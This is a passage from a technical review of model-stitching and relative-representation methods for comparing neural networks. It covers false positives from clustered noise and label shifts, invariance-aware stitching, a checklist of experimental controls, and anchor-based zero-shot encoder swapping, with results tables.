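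Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. Late layers may keep little except the image's class, which is all the stitched model needs. Or the map may be "hacking" the end network with unrealistic activations that happen to produce the right answers. To test for hacking, the researchers measured how far the stitched activations were from the end network's own, both for task-fitted maps and for maps fitted by direct matching. Activations from the task-fitted maps were usually further away, but not by the orders of magnitude the researchers had predicted, and they drew no firm conclusion.

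Both explanations may be true at once. At a late layer, the activations for cat photographs lie close together, and so do those for each of the other nine classes. To get every answer right, the map only has to send each of the ten clusters to an activation that the remaining layers classify correctly, such as the activation for one typical photograph from that class. The mapped activations can therefore lack everything that normally distinguishes one cat photograph from another at an early layer.

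Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, proposed that any measure of similarity should at least rate each layer of a network as more similar to itself than to the network's other layers. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of each network into every block of the same network. They then repeated the test between networks, where the correct match is the block at the same position. The table gives the percentage of blocks matched correctly. The last row gives the percentage expected from random guessing, with 8 ResNet blocks and 12 transformer blocks.

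| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.75 | 24.17 | 35.28 | 10.00 |
| Direct matching, ranked by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.39 | 11.85 |
| Direct matching, ranked by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.50 | 25.19 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.11 | 34.81 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

Within a single network, task-loss matching picked the right block in 51 of 80 cases for the ResNets and 29 of 120 for the transformers. Every fit started from the direct-matching solution, which is the identity map when a block is stitched to itself, so training moved away from a perfect match. Near-ties probably explain some of the errors, because tiny differences decide the ranking when many stitches reach almost full accuracy. But if distant layers tie with the layer itself, the score can't be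 used to tell layers apart.

Balogh and Jelasity then tested whether the stitched activations were *out of distribution*, meaning unlike those the end network normally produces at that layer. For each layer, they trained a separate classifier on the layer's genuine activations. If this classifier gives an activation the class scores f₁, …, f_K, the activation's energy is

E = −log(exp f₁ + … + exp f_K),

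which is low when at least one class gets a high score. They trained the classifier further so that activations for ordinary images had low energy and activations for unrelated images had high energy. Finally, they compared stitched with genuine activations by the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random stitched activation has higher energy than a random genuine one. At 0.5 the detector can't separate the two groups, and at 1 it separates them perfectly.

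With task-loss matching, the AUROC was close to 1 for many pairs of layers, while the stitched models' accuracy was mostly excellent. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. With direct matching, accuracy was high when the activations were ordinary and low when they were unusual. The pattern also appeared in a ResNet whose grids were all the same size, which rules out resizing as the cause.

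These results support the hacking hypothesis, but the detector only identifies unusual activations, which can still carry the correct information about the image. Testing whether stitching can succeed when the information itself is different requires front networks that demonstrably rely on something else.

### Colour, noise and birdsong

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built such networks using MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained ResNet-18s on several versions of the data. In one version, the background colour was random, so a network had to learn shape. In another, the digit was random and the label was the colour. A third had plain patches of colour with no digit.

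To compare these networks, they fitted and tested the stitching maps on images in which colour and digit always agreed, such as a 0 on red and a 1 on green. Over five training runs, the digit-trained end network alone averaged 97.8 per cent accuracy on these images. Inserting a map before its first residual block raised the average to 99.9 per cent, whether the front network had learned colour among random digits or colour alone. By the usual criterion, colour networks and shape networks are fully compatible.

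The same experiment casts doubt on whether a negative stitching penalty identifies the better front network. The network trained on plain colour patches scored only 68.6 per cent on the combined images, and putting the digit network's early layers in front raised this to 98.5 per cent. By this measure, each network's early layers appear better than the other's. Even stitching the digit network to itself raised its accuracy from 97.8 to 99.5 per cent, so the map itself must add useful processing.

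These front networks could still have passed on shape information that they had not learned to use. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues took an end network trained on grey digits and fitted the map using only plain colour patches, with each colour standing for a digit. The patches contained no shape information, yet accuracy was 100 per cent at every cut. However, in a test on one end network, an untrained front network also reached 100 per cent at every cut. Even random layers keep ten plain colours well apart, so this success does not depend on what the front network learned in training.

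They then removed the front network. For each class, they drew one random list of numbers as a cluster centre and added noise to it to make thousands of artificial activations. A map fitted to these clusters gave full accuracy in the digit network. With a thousand clusters, the procedure also worked in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for the ImageNet-scale experiments. "Stylized" is a version of ImageNet with misleading surface textures, which force a network to rely more on shape. Each stitched model was tested on the front network's kind of data. The reference is the end network's accuracy on its own task, except in the first row, where it is the Stylized network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images.

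| Front → end | Before block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final classifier | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes → birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

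The birdsong network had learned to recognise ten bird species from spectrograms, pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time. In the stitched model, the birdsong network's later layers sorted photographs into ten ImageNet classes.

Most of these results come from single runs, with no tuning of how the map was fitted, so small differences from the reference mean little. The Stylized network could not be stitched into the ImageNet network at any cut, which Smith and colleagues attribute to its generally weak performance. Noise also failed at the two earliest cuts. With VGG19, an older network without a ResNet's shortcut connections between layers, noise worked in digit-trained networks but gave very mixed results in colour-trained ones. In one colour-trained network, accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 per cent depending on the map's random starting values.

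The birdsong result is also weaker than it looks. It reaches the reference only at the last cut, where only the birdsong network's final linear classifier remains. This classifier computes Wz + c, where W has one row for each of the ten classes. If those rows are linearly independent, the stitching matrix M = W⁺P gives WM = P for any classifier weights P, so the map can turn the birdsong classifier into any linear classifier of the front network's activations. The 88.4 per cent result shows only that a linear classifier can separate ten ImageNet classes using activations from a network trained on ImageNet. The reference is not a like-for-like comparison either, since ten kinds of photograph may be easier to tell apart than ten birds' songs.

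This objection doesn't apply to the noise results at the third, fourth and fifth blocks, where fixed nonlinear layers still come after the map. These layers were trained on photographs, yet they separated a thousand clusters of random numbers almost perfectly.

### Coarse similarity or free relabelling

Clustered noise has almost no similarity structure. Each coordinate of a cluster centre is a random number between 0 and 1, so two different centres have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 (the average product is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3). At the noise level Smith and colleagues normally used, two points in the same cluster have a cosine similarity of about 0.97. The similarity table therefore contains roughly two values, one for pairs in the same cluster and one for pairs in different clusters.

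The successful stitch could be evidence that a classifier needs only coarse similarity, and that finer relations, such as two breeds of dog being closer to each other than to a truck, hardly matter for the answer. Or it may only mean that a flexible map can attach any label to any cluster, as long as the clusters are far enough apart.

Smith and colleagues designed the label-shift experiment to test this possibility. They cut a network in two, stitched the halves back together with a map, and fitted the map with every label moved up by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as correct if the stitched model answered 8. Because both halves come from the same network, the similarity structure before the cut is exactly what the later layers normally receive. Stitching still worked at later layers in networks trained on grey digits, colours or both, across three training runs of each. At early layers,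 the grey-digit networks always lost some accuracy. The same activations can therefore support either the original or the shifted labels, depending only on which labels are used to fit the map.

Geometry helps explain why relabelling is easy at late layers. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) tracked the average activation for each class (the class mean) through long training runs. After subtracting the overall mean, they found that the class means became nearly equal in length, with nearly equal angles between all pairs. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (2026) gives the general definition of this state, in which the activations in the last hidden layer concentrate around their class means and the centred class means form a simplex, which for three classes is an equilateral triangle.

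Suppose the means of classes 0, 1 and 2 lie on a circle at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. A rotation by 120 degrees takes class 0 to class 1, class 1 to class 2, and class 2 to class 0. This changes every label but preserves every distance and angle. With ten fully collapsed classes, an orthogonal map exists for each of the 10! = 3,628,800 possible assignments of labels. Restricting the stitching map to rotations and reflections would therefore not prevent relabelling at such a layer. The same symmetry makes it hard to match two networks without knowing which inputs correspond.

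The noise experiment doesn't establish the first reading, because the map can restore the finer relations. Just before the final classifier of a ResNet-50, each activation has 2,048 numbers, enough for a linear map to send the 1,000 cluster centres exactly to the ImageNet network's own class means, which are separated by uneven angles. So the later layers may have received the usual relations between classes from the map rather than from the noise. An orthogonal map could not do this, because it would keep the angles between the clusters equal. If a stitch from noise still succeeded with an orthogonal map, the case for coarse similarity would be much stronger.

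Smith and colleagues favour clustering as the explanation. They describe the map and end network together as a "complex but fixed probe", meaning that the pair only tests whether the classes can be separated in the front network's activations. When they widened the noise clusters tenfold in a digit network cut before its third block, accuracy fell to 96.0 per cent, having been above the original network's 98 per cent. The drop fits their explanation but is small, and they tested only one digit network and one colour network this way.

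So the evidence favours relabelling, although the first reading holds in a limited sense. Knowing which points lie together is enough to name a cluster if someone supplies a label for each one, but it is not enough for a task that depends on differences within a cluster. Smith and colleagues also joined an encoder trained on images of clothing to a decoder trained on digits. When they paired each type of clothing with a digit and matched images within each pair at random, the decoder drew a recognisable but blurry version of the paired digit, not a particular handwritten example. They suggest that the output is close to an average of all the images in the class.

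Almudévar and Ortega prove a result that puts these false positives in perspective. Let Y be the correct label, and let Z₁ and Z₂ be the front and end networks' activations at the cut. If the end network's later layers make the best possible use of Z₂, and any map is allowed, then a stitch with no loss exists exactly when

I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) = 0.

This condition means that once the front network's activation is known, the end network's activation adds no information about the label. If colour and digit always agree, a front network that encodes only colour satisfies it. The successful stitch then indicates that both networks can identify the label, but not that they extract the same features from the image.

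### What direct matching fixes

Direct matching rules out the more extreme cases. For a network stitched to itself, it yields the identity map, so the stitched model would give the original labels and fail the label-shift test. It can't be applied to clustered noise, because it needs the end network's activation for the same input, and the noise doesn't come from any input. Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching as a compromise between comparing geometry and comparing performance.

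In the layer-matching test between separate transformers, direct matching ranked by accuracy found the right block in only 11.85 per cent of cases, barely better than guessing. CKA did better but was still wrong about two-thirds of the time, so neighbouring layers in transformers of this size may simply be hard to tell apart.

Direct matching can also make a usable front network look incompatible. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* studies two large pretrained vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, and finds that a very small mismatch at an early cut can grow into a large one by the last layer. Its remedy is to choose the map so that the stitched model's final features match the end network's, instead of matching features at the cut.

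The same experiments add to the evidence that a failed stitch may only reflect a poor fit. When DINOv2's first two layers fed into SigLIP2, fitting the stitch to the task alone gave 25.1 per cent accuracy on a satellite-image task, whereas matching the final features first and then fitting to the task gave 51.7 per cent. This is a reason to doubt Balogh and Jelasity's view that failure under task-loss matching is reasonable evidence that two networks are dissimilar.

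A more basic problem is that direct matching compares activations only for the inputs in the data set. If colour and shape always agree in those inputs, a map can learn to produce the end network's shape-based activations from colour. Athanasiadis and colleagues found this problem when they trained a front network on photographs with an added pixel pattern whose colour indicated the class, then stitched it into a network trained on ordinary photographs. At deep layers, agreement was high with every fitting objective they tried, including direct matching.

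### Inputs that the front network cannot tell apart

Exposing this kind of shortcut requires inputs that separate the two cues. Athanasiadis and colleagues use the front network to generate them. For each training image x, they start with random noise and adjust it in 200 small steps until the front network's activation at the cut is almost the same as for x. The result, x′, may look nothing like x.

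They then fit the stitching map on the generated inputs, using the end network's response to x′ as the target, and test the stitched model on ordinary images. They call this *invariance-aware* stitching because the front network is invariant to the differences between x and x′.

Suppose the front network detects only colour and the end network only shape. If x is a 0 on a red background, x′ might be a red image with no digit. The front network gives both images the same activation, but the end network outputs a confident "0" for x and an uncertain prediction for x′. Ordinary stitching would train the map to turn the shared activation into a confident "0", whereas invariance-aware stitching trains it to reproduce the end network's uncertain prediction for x′. The stitched model is then also uncertain when tested on x, and its disagreement with the end network shows that the two networks rely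 on different cues.

To score agreement on an image, they use the two lists of class probabilities, g from the end network and h from the stitched model, and compute

g·h / max(g·g, h·h).

The score equals 1 when the lists are identical. If the end network assigns probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes and the stitched model assigns 0.5 to each, the score is 0.5/0.82, or about 0.61.

The method compares the networks' similarity structure on more inputs. In the front network's similarity table, x and x′ are nearly identical. The test checks whether they are also close for the end network, which could not be determined from ordinary photographs alone.

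In the main experiments, Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four kinds of front network into one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10: that ResNet-18 itself, a copy trained from different random weights, a network trained largely without labels, and the network that relied on the coloured pixels. With ordinary stitching, all four reached high agreement at deep layers. With invariance-aware stitching, agreement fell more steeply from each front network to the next, and for the pixel-trained network it quickly dropped to chance.

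In another experiment, the pixel patterns appeared only in the images used to fit and test the map, so neither network had seen them before. Athanasiadis and colleagues swapped the patterns between classes and measured how much agreement fell. A large fall would mean that the stitched model relied on the patterns. The fall was large with all the ordinary fitting objectives, so a stitching map can pick up a cue that neither network was trained to use. The invariance-aware versions of these objectives largely prevented this.

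Adversarially robust networks are trained on images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. Balogh and Jelasity had stitched them to ordinary networks with little loss, but invariance-aware stitching later revealed clear differences between the two kinds, even on unaltered photographs. Agreement was highest between two robust networks.

This last result also suggests how the method could be too strict. Athanasiadis and colleagues cite earlier findings that ordinary networks have idiosyncratic invariances, which adversarial training reduces. Two such networks might use the same cues in every real photograph but respond differently to the strange images the procedure generates. A low score would then reflect behaviour on inputs that never occur in practice. Even networks that differed only in their random starting weights agreed less under this test than under ordinary stitching.

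The method also has practical limits. It can't use the true labels as the fitting target, because x and x′ have the same label, which gives no information about how the end network responds to x′. In a small vision transformer, a map fitted to the end network's output probabilities still exploited the pixel patterns to some extent. In a larger one, this objective failed to recover the obvious map when the front and end networks were identical. Generating an altered version of every training image takes a lot of computation, and the method has so far been tested only on image classifiers. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard for how similar two networks are, and they judge their method by whether it ranks pairs of networks in the expected order.

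### Controls for a stitching experiment

A particle physics study shows how much controls can change a conclusion. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) compared two networks that identify jets, or sprays of particles, produced by top quarks. The networks had the same design, but one received every particle in a jet and the other received a summary known to leave out much of the jet. At a setting that accepts half of the real top-quark jets, the first network wrongly accepted one in 291 background jets, while the second wrongly accepted one in 136. In principle, the second network could have done worse because information was missing or because its later layers made poor use of what they received.

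Rai and Ganguly fed the output of the second network's early layers into the first network's later layers. The stitched model accepted one background jet in 128 to 136, depending on the cut. The better later layers therefore did not help, which suggests that information was missing. Rai and Ganguly had chosen this case to test stitching itself, because they already knew the answer. When they later gave the second network a fuller description of each jet, it went from accepting one background jet in 136 to one in 248, as the diagnosis predicted.

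The choice of score mattered greatly. By AUROC, the field's most common measure, the stitched models retained 98 to 101 per cent of the end network's performance at every cut, which would have suggested the networks were interchangeable.

Stitching each network to itself was also important because the map in this design passes on a single list of numbers for the whole jet, which loses information whichever network supplies the early layers. At the earliest cut, the first network stitched to itself kept only 29 per cent of its original score. Its early layers kept 20 per cent when joined to the second network's later layers, which would suggest near-total incompatibility without the 29 per cent for comparison.

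Taken with the false positives above, this suggests the following checks for anyone running a stitching test.

1. Stitch the front network to itself and the end network to itself, at the same cut and with the same kind of map, and compare the result with these scores as well as with the unstitched end network.
2. Replace the front network with an untrained one of the same design. If the score hardly changes, the front network's training is not what made the stitch work.
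3. Train a linear classifier directly on the front network's activations. If it does as well as the stitched model, the end network's later layers may be contributing nothing. This is most likely when the cut is just before the final classifier.
4. Fit the map to clustered noise and to shifted labels. If these also succeed, a high score at that cut shows only that the classes are separable.
5. Test on inputs where possible cues disagree, such as a digit on the "wrong" background colour. If the data contain no such inputs, generate some from the front network as in invariance-aware stitching.
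6. Include a pair of networks with a known difference, and check that the chosen score can detect it. Agreement on individual inputs is more informative than overall accuracy.
7. Fit the map by both task-loss matching and direct matching, and check whether its outputs resemble the end network's normal activations. A stitch that works only with unusual activations is poor evidence of a shared similarity structure.
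8. Stitch in both directions, repeat with several training runs and several starting points for the map, and try a better starting point before interpreting a failure as incompatibility.

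## Encoding inputs by their similarities to anchors

A stitching map converts activations into the end network's axes, so the layers after the cut don't have to work from similarities alone. With relative representations, a new decoder has to learn the task from similarities to the anchors. If another encoder gives nearly the same similarities, it can replace the first encoder without further training.

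### The procedure

Moschella and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Choose K anchor inputs and fix their order. The main experiments use random examples.
2. Pass the anchors through the first encoder to get their activations a₁, …, a_K.
3. Replace the activation x of each training input with its relative representation, r = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, a_K)).
4. Train a decoder to do the task with r as its only input. This is the *relative decoder*.
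5. Pass the same anchors, in the same order, through a second encoder, and compute each test input's cosines to them there.
6. Feed these lists to the relative decoder without changing any weights.

Suppose the first encoder places x at (4, 3) and the two anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that r = (0.8, 0.6), and the relative decoder has learned to output yes when the first cosine is larger. A second encoder might output three numbers instead of two, placing x at (−3, 0, 4) and the anchors at (0, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 0). The cosines are again 0.8 and 0.6, so the relative decoder still outputs yes. A decoder trained on the first encoder's raw coordinates could not accept the second encoder's output, because it takes only two numbers as input.

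The relative decoder is still an ordinary network with fixed weights and axes, but each axis now represents similarity to a particular anchor input, which any encoder can compute from its activations. The two encoders share only the list of anchor inputs.

Maiorca points out that this makes it easier to add networks. Connecting ten networks in every direction takes 90 stitching maps, but relative representations need only ten sets of anchor activations. However, pretrained decoders can't take a list of cosines as input, so someone has to train a new one. The test therefore doesn't use the layers that originally followed the activations.

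In some experiments, the encoder and decoder are trained together with the cosine step between them, so the encoder can learn to represent in angles the information the decoder uses. In others, only the decoder is trained, using the outputs of a frozen, pretrained encoder. Success with frozen encoders is better evidence about ordinary networks, which are trained without anchors.

### The assumption about angles

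The swap is exact if the second encoder's activations have the same angles as the first's. Moschella and colleagues assume that changing the random starting weights, the order of the data or other training settings transforms the activations by some function T with

angle(Txᵢ, Txⱼ) = angle(xᵢ, xⱼ)

for every pair of inputs. They don't derive this from a theory of training. They take it as an observed regularity and test it by swapping encoders. Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling all satisfy the condition. Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, adds that cosines also stay the same if every point is rescaled by a different positive factor, so the two encoders may disagree completely about lengths.

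Shifting an encoder's embeddings changes the cosines between them. An offset from the origin causes no errors, however, if the second encoder's embeddings are a rotated copy of the first's, because the rotation applies to the offset as well as the points. Errors arise when the two sets of embeddings are off-centre in different ways. If a network has no normalisation step to centre its activations, one can subtract their mean from every point before computing the cosines, which requires no information from the other encoder.

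The assumption is too simple for some pairs of networks. In a later chapter, Moschella re-encodes the activations of pretrained image and text models with several similarity measures and checks which measure makes two models look most alike. The best measure varies with the model and the data set, so no single class of transformations relates all the models. This matters less when a decoder can tolerate larger errors in the cosines.

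### Parallel and out-of-domain anchors

Two image encoders can use the same photographs as anchors, but an English and a Japanese text encoder have no usable inputs in common. They can instead use parallel anchors, where each sentence in the English encoder's list has its Japanese translation at the same position in the Japanese encoder's list. Each review is then compared only with anchors in its own language, and the relative decoder receives lists of similarities whose entries correspond across languages.

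The stitching is zero-shot in that no training follows the swap, but the method needs paired data. The pairs serve the same purpose as in direct matching, where they determine the map.

Anchors can also be examples from outside the task's own data, such as Wikipedia sentences for a task about product reviews. These *out-of-domain anchors* work as long as both encoders can represent them sensibly, which is plausible for encoders pretrained on a wide range of text.

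### Comparing word vectors without a decoder

Moschella and colleagues first tested whether relative representations match across two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec. Both sets represent each word as a list of numbers, but they were trained on different collections of text. The researchers re-encoded about 20,000 English words, using 300 random words as anchors. They then took each word's relative representation from one set and searched for the most similar ones in the other.

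The nearest match was usually the word itself. The mean reciprocal rank, an average that counts a first place as 1, a second place as 1/2 and so on, was 0.94 from FastText to Word2Vec and 0.98 in the other direction, compared with 0.00 using raw coordinates.

They also compared each word's ten nearest neighbours in the two sets using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined. The averages were 0.34 and 0.39. Maiorca describes these figures as average overlap, correcting the original paper, which says that the neighbourhoods match exactly 34 and 39 per cent of the time. Two lists of ten that share five words have an index of 5/15, or 0.33, so about half of a typical word's neighbours are the same in both sets.

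A third score, the average cosine between a word's two relative representations, was 0.86. This score can be high even when the other two are low. When the researchers repeated the test with two vision transformers on CIFAR-10 photographs and 500 anchors, the average cosine was 0.97, but the Jaccard index was only 0.11 and the mean reciprocal rank about 0.3. If the embeddings of all the photographs lie in a narrow cone, even different photographs have similar lists of cosines. Exact matches are also harder to find among thousands of photographs from only ten classes.

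Re-encoding also changes the similarities between items within a single space. Maiorca reports a correlation of 0.79 between the pairwise similarities of FastText words before and after re-encoding, and 0.78 for Word2Vec words. One reason is that directions in which the anchors differ widely affect the list of cosines more than directions in which they barely differ.

Moschella and colleagues also trained about 2,000 networks to classify scientific papers by subject in the Cora citation graph, varying the random seed, depth, optimiser and other settings. Networks whose relative representations were closer to those of one accurate reference network tended to be more accurate themselves. Over the course of training, the mean correlation between this closeness and accuracy was 0.955, excluding networks that never reached 50 per cent accuracy on validation data. Accurate networks therefore seem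 to share much of their cosine structure on this task. But part of the correlation over training is expected, because a network early in training is both inaccurate and unlike any finished network.

### Two losses

A swapped encoder can do worse than the original for two reasons. The cosines may lack information that the raw activations contain, or the two encoders may give different cosines. Comparing three scores separates these causes: a normal decoder with its own encoder, a relative decoder with its own encoder, and the same relative decoder with another encoder. The drop from the first score to the second is the *re-encoding loss*, and the drop from the second to the third is the *swapping loss*.

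The next table does this for frozen encoders. The text tasks use four language models (two versions of BERT, plus ELECTRA and RoBERTa). The image tasks use four networks pretrained on ImageNet (three vision transformers and RexNet, a convolutional network), and the figures average all 12 possible swaps. The scores are weighted F1 percentages, which account for both false positives and false negatives and reach 100 for a perfect classifier. The losses are in points, calculated before rounding.

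| Task (number of classes) | Own encoder, absolute | Own encoder, relative | Other encoder, relative | Re-encoding loss | Swapping loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, good or bad (2) | 87.8 | 85.1 | 72.4 | 2.7 | 12.7 |
| Amazon reviews, stars (5) | 55.4 | 48.9 | 33.2 | 6.4 | 15.7 |
| TREC question types (6) | 91.7 | 88.1 | 75.9 | 3.6 | 12.2 |
| DBpedia topics (14) | 98.6 | 97.4 | 80.5 | 1.2 | 17.0 |
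| CIFAR-100, coarse (20) | 89.2 | 87.9 | 74.5 | 1.2 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100, fine (100) | 82.9 | 81.7 | 60.7 | 1.2 | 20.9 |
| ImageNet (1,000) | 78.7 | 77.4 | 46.5 | 1.3 | 31.0 |

The re-encoding loss is small almost everywhere, so for these tasks an encoder's cosine similarities to the anchors contain nearly everything that a decoder trained on them needs. This is good evidence that these similarities suffice. The encoders were frozen, so the small loss can't be a result of training them to work with anchors.

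The swapping loss is much larger than the re-encoding loss in every row. On ImageNet, a relative decoder loses two fifths of its score when it receives another encoder's cosines, and swaps scored between 30.8 and 62.2. The DBpedia scores also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 21 points. These results are far above chance, which is 0.1 per cent for ImageNet, so the encoders share a great deal of structure, though less than one might infer from the small re-encoding loss.

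The two CIFAR-100 rows use the same photographs and encoders and differ only in how fine the classes are. The re-encoding loss is the same in both, but the swapping loss rises from 13 points with the coarse classes to 21 with the fine ones. A plausible explanation is that the encoders agree more often on a photograph's broad group than on the finer distinctions within it.

On CIFAR-100, decoders trained on RexNet lost the most performance when the encoder was swapped. With coarse classes, they lost 24 points on average, compared with 8 to 11 for the others. Moschella and colleagues suspect that the number of anchors matters, because RexNet is the only encoder whose activations have more dimensions (1,280) than there were anchors. But RexNet's own re-encoding loss was below 2 points, so the anchors captured most of what its decoder needed. RexNet was also the only convolutional network of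 the four, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The original paper doesn't restrict the RexNet result to CIFAR-100, but Maiorca does. On ImageNet, decoders trained on one of the vision transformers had the largest average loss, 38 points.

Re-encoding lowers classification scores by similarly small amounts when the encoder and decoder are trained together. Convolutional networks trained from scratch with the cosine step scored 97.9 on MNIST, compared with 98.0 without it. The largest drop across the four image data sets was on CIFAR-100, from 68.9 to 66.7.

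Moschella reports the *stitching index*, the ratio of swapped to unswapped performance, for several similarity measures on Cora. The index can be high even when accuracy is poor. One measure, based on the largest difference in any single coordinate, has a perfect index of 1.00 but an accuracy of 12 per cent with seven classes. Swapping did not lower accuracy because the decoder was already no better than guessing with its own encoder.

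### Autoencoders

For image reconstruction, Moschella and colleagues trained each autoencoder five times with different random seeds, then combined encoders and decoders across runs. Here they trained the encoders jointly with their relative decoders, using 500 anchors and 500-dimensional activations. The table gives the mean squared error in thousandths, the unit stated in Maiorca's thesis.

| Data set | Own encoder, absolute | Own encoder, relative | Other encoder, relative | Other encoder, absolute |
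|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.66 | 1.18 | 2.83 | 97.79 |
| Fashion MNIST | 1.57 | 3.59 | 6.37 | 120.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.94 | 2.83 | 5.39 | 86.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.13 | 3.50 | 18.03 | 97.17 |
| Mean | 1.58 | 2.78 | 8.16 | 100.56 |

The original paper describes the advantage over absolute coordinates after a swap as "up to two orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100. Maiorca corrects this to a factor of 5 to 35, which fits the reported errors. The largest ratio is on MNIST, where the error was 97.79 with absolute coordinates and 2.83 with relative ones, a factor of about 35. The smallest is for variational autoencoders, a variant whose training also keeps the distribution of activations close to a standard shape. Their error on Fashion MNIST was 118.96 with absolute coordinates and 24.03 with relative ones, a factor of about 5.

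The stitched model still has about five times the error of an ordinary, unswapped autoencoder. On average, re-encoding multiplies the error by 1.8, and swapping multiplies it by another 2.9. The variational autoencoders show the same pattern, with average error rising from 2.84 to 5.22 after re-encoding and to 14.97 after swapping.

Moschella and colleagues find the stitched images almost indistinguishable from the unstitched ones in their examples, so these errors may still be hard to see. But re-encoding clearly harms performance more here than in classification, even though the encoders could adapt to it during training. Reconstruction requires far more detail than a class label, and cosines discard the lengths of the activations. The CIFAR-100 result after a swap also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.46 around a mean of 18.03.

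### Reviews in four languages

The cross-language test used Amazon reviews in English, Spanish, French and Japanese. For each language, Moschella and colleagues froze a separately pretrained RoBERTa model and trained a decoder to classify reviews as good or bad. They tried two sets of parallel anchors, one made up of English reviews and their machine translations, and the other of 768 sentences drawn at random from 3,338 Wikipedia sentences available in all four languages.

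The table gives F1 scores in per cent for decoders trained on English reviews only.

| Encoder and reviews | Absolute | Relative, translated reviews as anchors | Relative, Wikipedia anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

A decoder that had never been trained on Spanish reviews classified most of them correctly, even with anchors unrelated to shopping. The Japanese result is much weaker, since guessing would score about 50.

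Comparing these scores with the English decoder's 90.1 overstates the loss from swapping, because the swap also changes the reviews, and some languages may have harder reviews or a weaker encoder. A fairer baseline is a relative decoder trained on the new language, which scored 90.0 for Spanish, 85.7 for French and 81.0 for Japanese with translated anchors. The English decoder scores about 7 points below this baseline for Spanish and French and 15 below it for Japanese. The image averages above don't have this problem, because every encoder appears equally often on both sides.

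A two-class task is also a noisy test of incompatibility. When a decoder receives coordinates in an unrelated orientation, its single decision boundary may still partly separate the classes, with the labels either correct or swapped. Scores with absolute coordinates ranged from 33.2 to 66.5 across all language pairs. The 66.5 came from French reviews with a Japanese decoder, and it was higher than the 63.9 from relative representations with Wikipedia anchors.

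Predicting the number of stars is harder. With translated anchors, re-encoding lowered the English decoder's score on English reviews from 65.5 to 61.2. With the same encoding, the decoder scored 51.7 on Spanish reviews, 49.2 on French and 37.3 on Japanese.

On the same task, Moschella and colleagues tested XLM-R, a single model pretrained on many languages. Its absolute coordinates already work across languages. An English decoder scored 58.0 on Japanese reviews with absolute coordinates and 48.5 with relative representations. Relative representations lowered the score in all 16 combinations of languages. If two sets of activations already have compatible axes, converting them to cosines only discards information, and a jointly trained model may be the better choice.

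### Raw coordinates and fitted maps as baselines

Moschella and colleagues compare many of their results with a swap that uses absolute coordinates, which scores close to chance. On ImageNet, for example, this swap scored 0.07 and 0.08 per cent for the two encoders whose activations were the same size. The researchers take this contrast as proof that relative representations are essential to zero-shot stitching.

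We should expect a fixed decoder to fail, since even a rotation that preserves every angle and distance can change its outputs. The baseline confirms that the encoders' axes differ, but it can't measure how much structure the encoders share or how much of that structure the cosines preserve. Moschella's thesis therefore treats the baseline as a lower bound.

The thesis makes a more demanding comparison by testing relative representations against fitted affine, linear and orthogonal maps on nine data sets, with the same parallel anchors for every method. The most informative comparison is with the rotation of unit-length activations, which also relies on angles alone but whose output is passed to a decoder trained on absolute coordinates. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the data sets.

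| Data set | Own encoder, absolute | Relative representations | Rotation of unit-length activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95 | 80 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100, fine classes | 76 | 30 | 68 |
| MNIST | 96 | 50 | 90 |
| TREC | 87 | 36 | 77 |
| DBpedia | 78 | 16 | 60 |

Relative representations did worse on all nine data sets. The rotation's success shows that the encoders' angles matched well enough for most classifications, so a lack of shared structure can't explain the whole gap. The Procrustes fit probably does better because it finds the one rotation that best suits all the anchors, so errors at individual anchors partly cancel. A relative representation passes all of those errors to the decoder, which was trained only on the first encoder's cosines.

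The later test's relative score of 16 per cent on DBpedia is also far below the 80.5 per cent in the original experiments. The later test used a larger set of language models and simple linear classifiers as decoders, and its unstitched score was also lower. The choice of decoder and encoders may therefore affect the outcome as much as the angles do. A failed swap is weak evidence that two encoders arrange their inputs differently, especially if nobody has tried a rotation on the same pair.

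## When similarities are mathematically enough

In most of the classification experiments, replacing coordinates with similarities reduced accuracy only slightly. For a linear decoder, a few lines of algebra show when the replacement loses no accuracy.

### A linear readout as a sum of similarities

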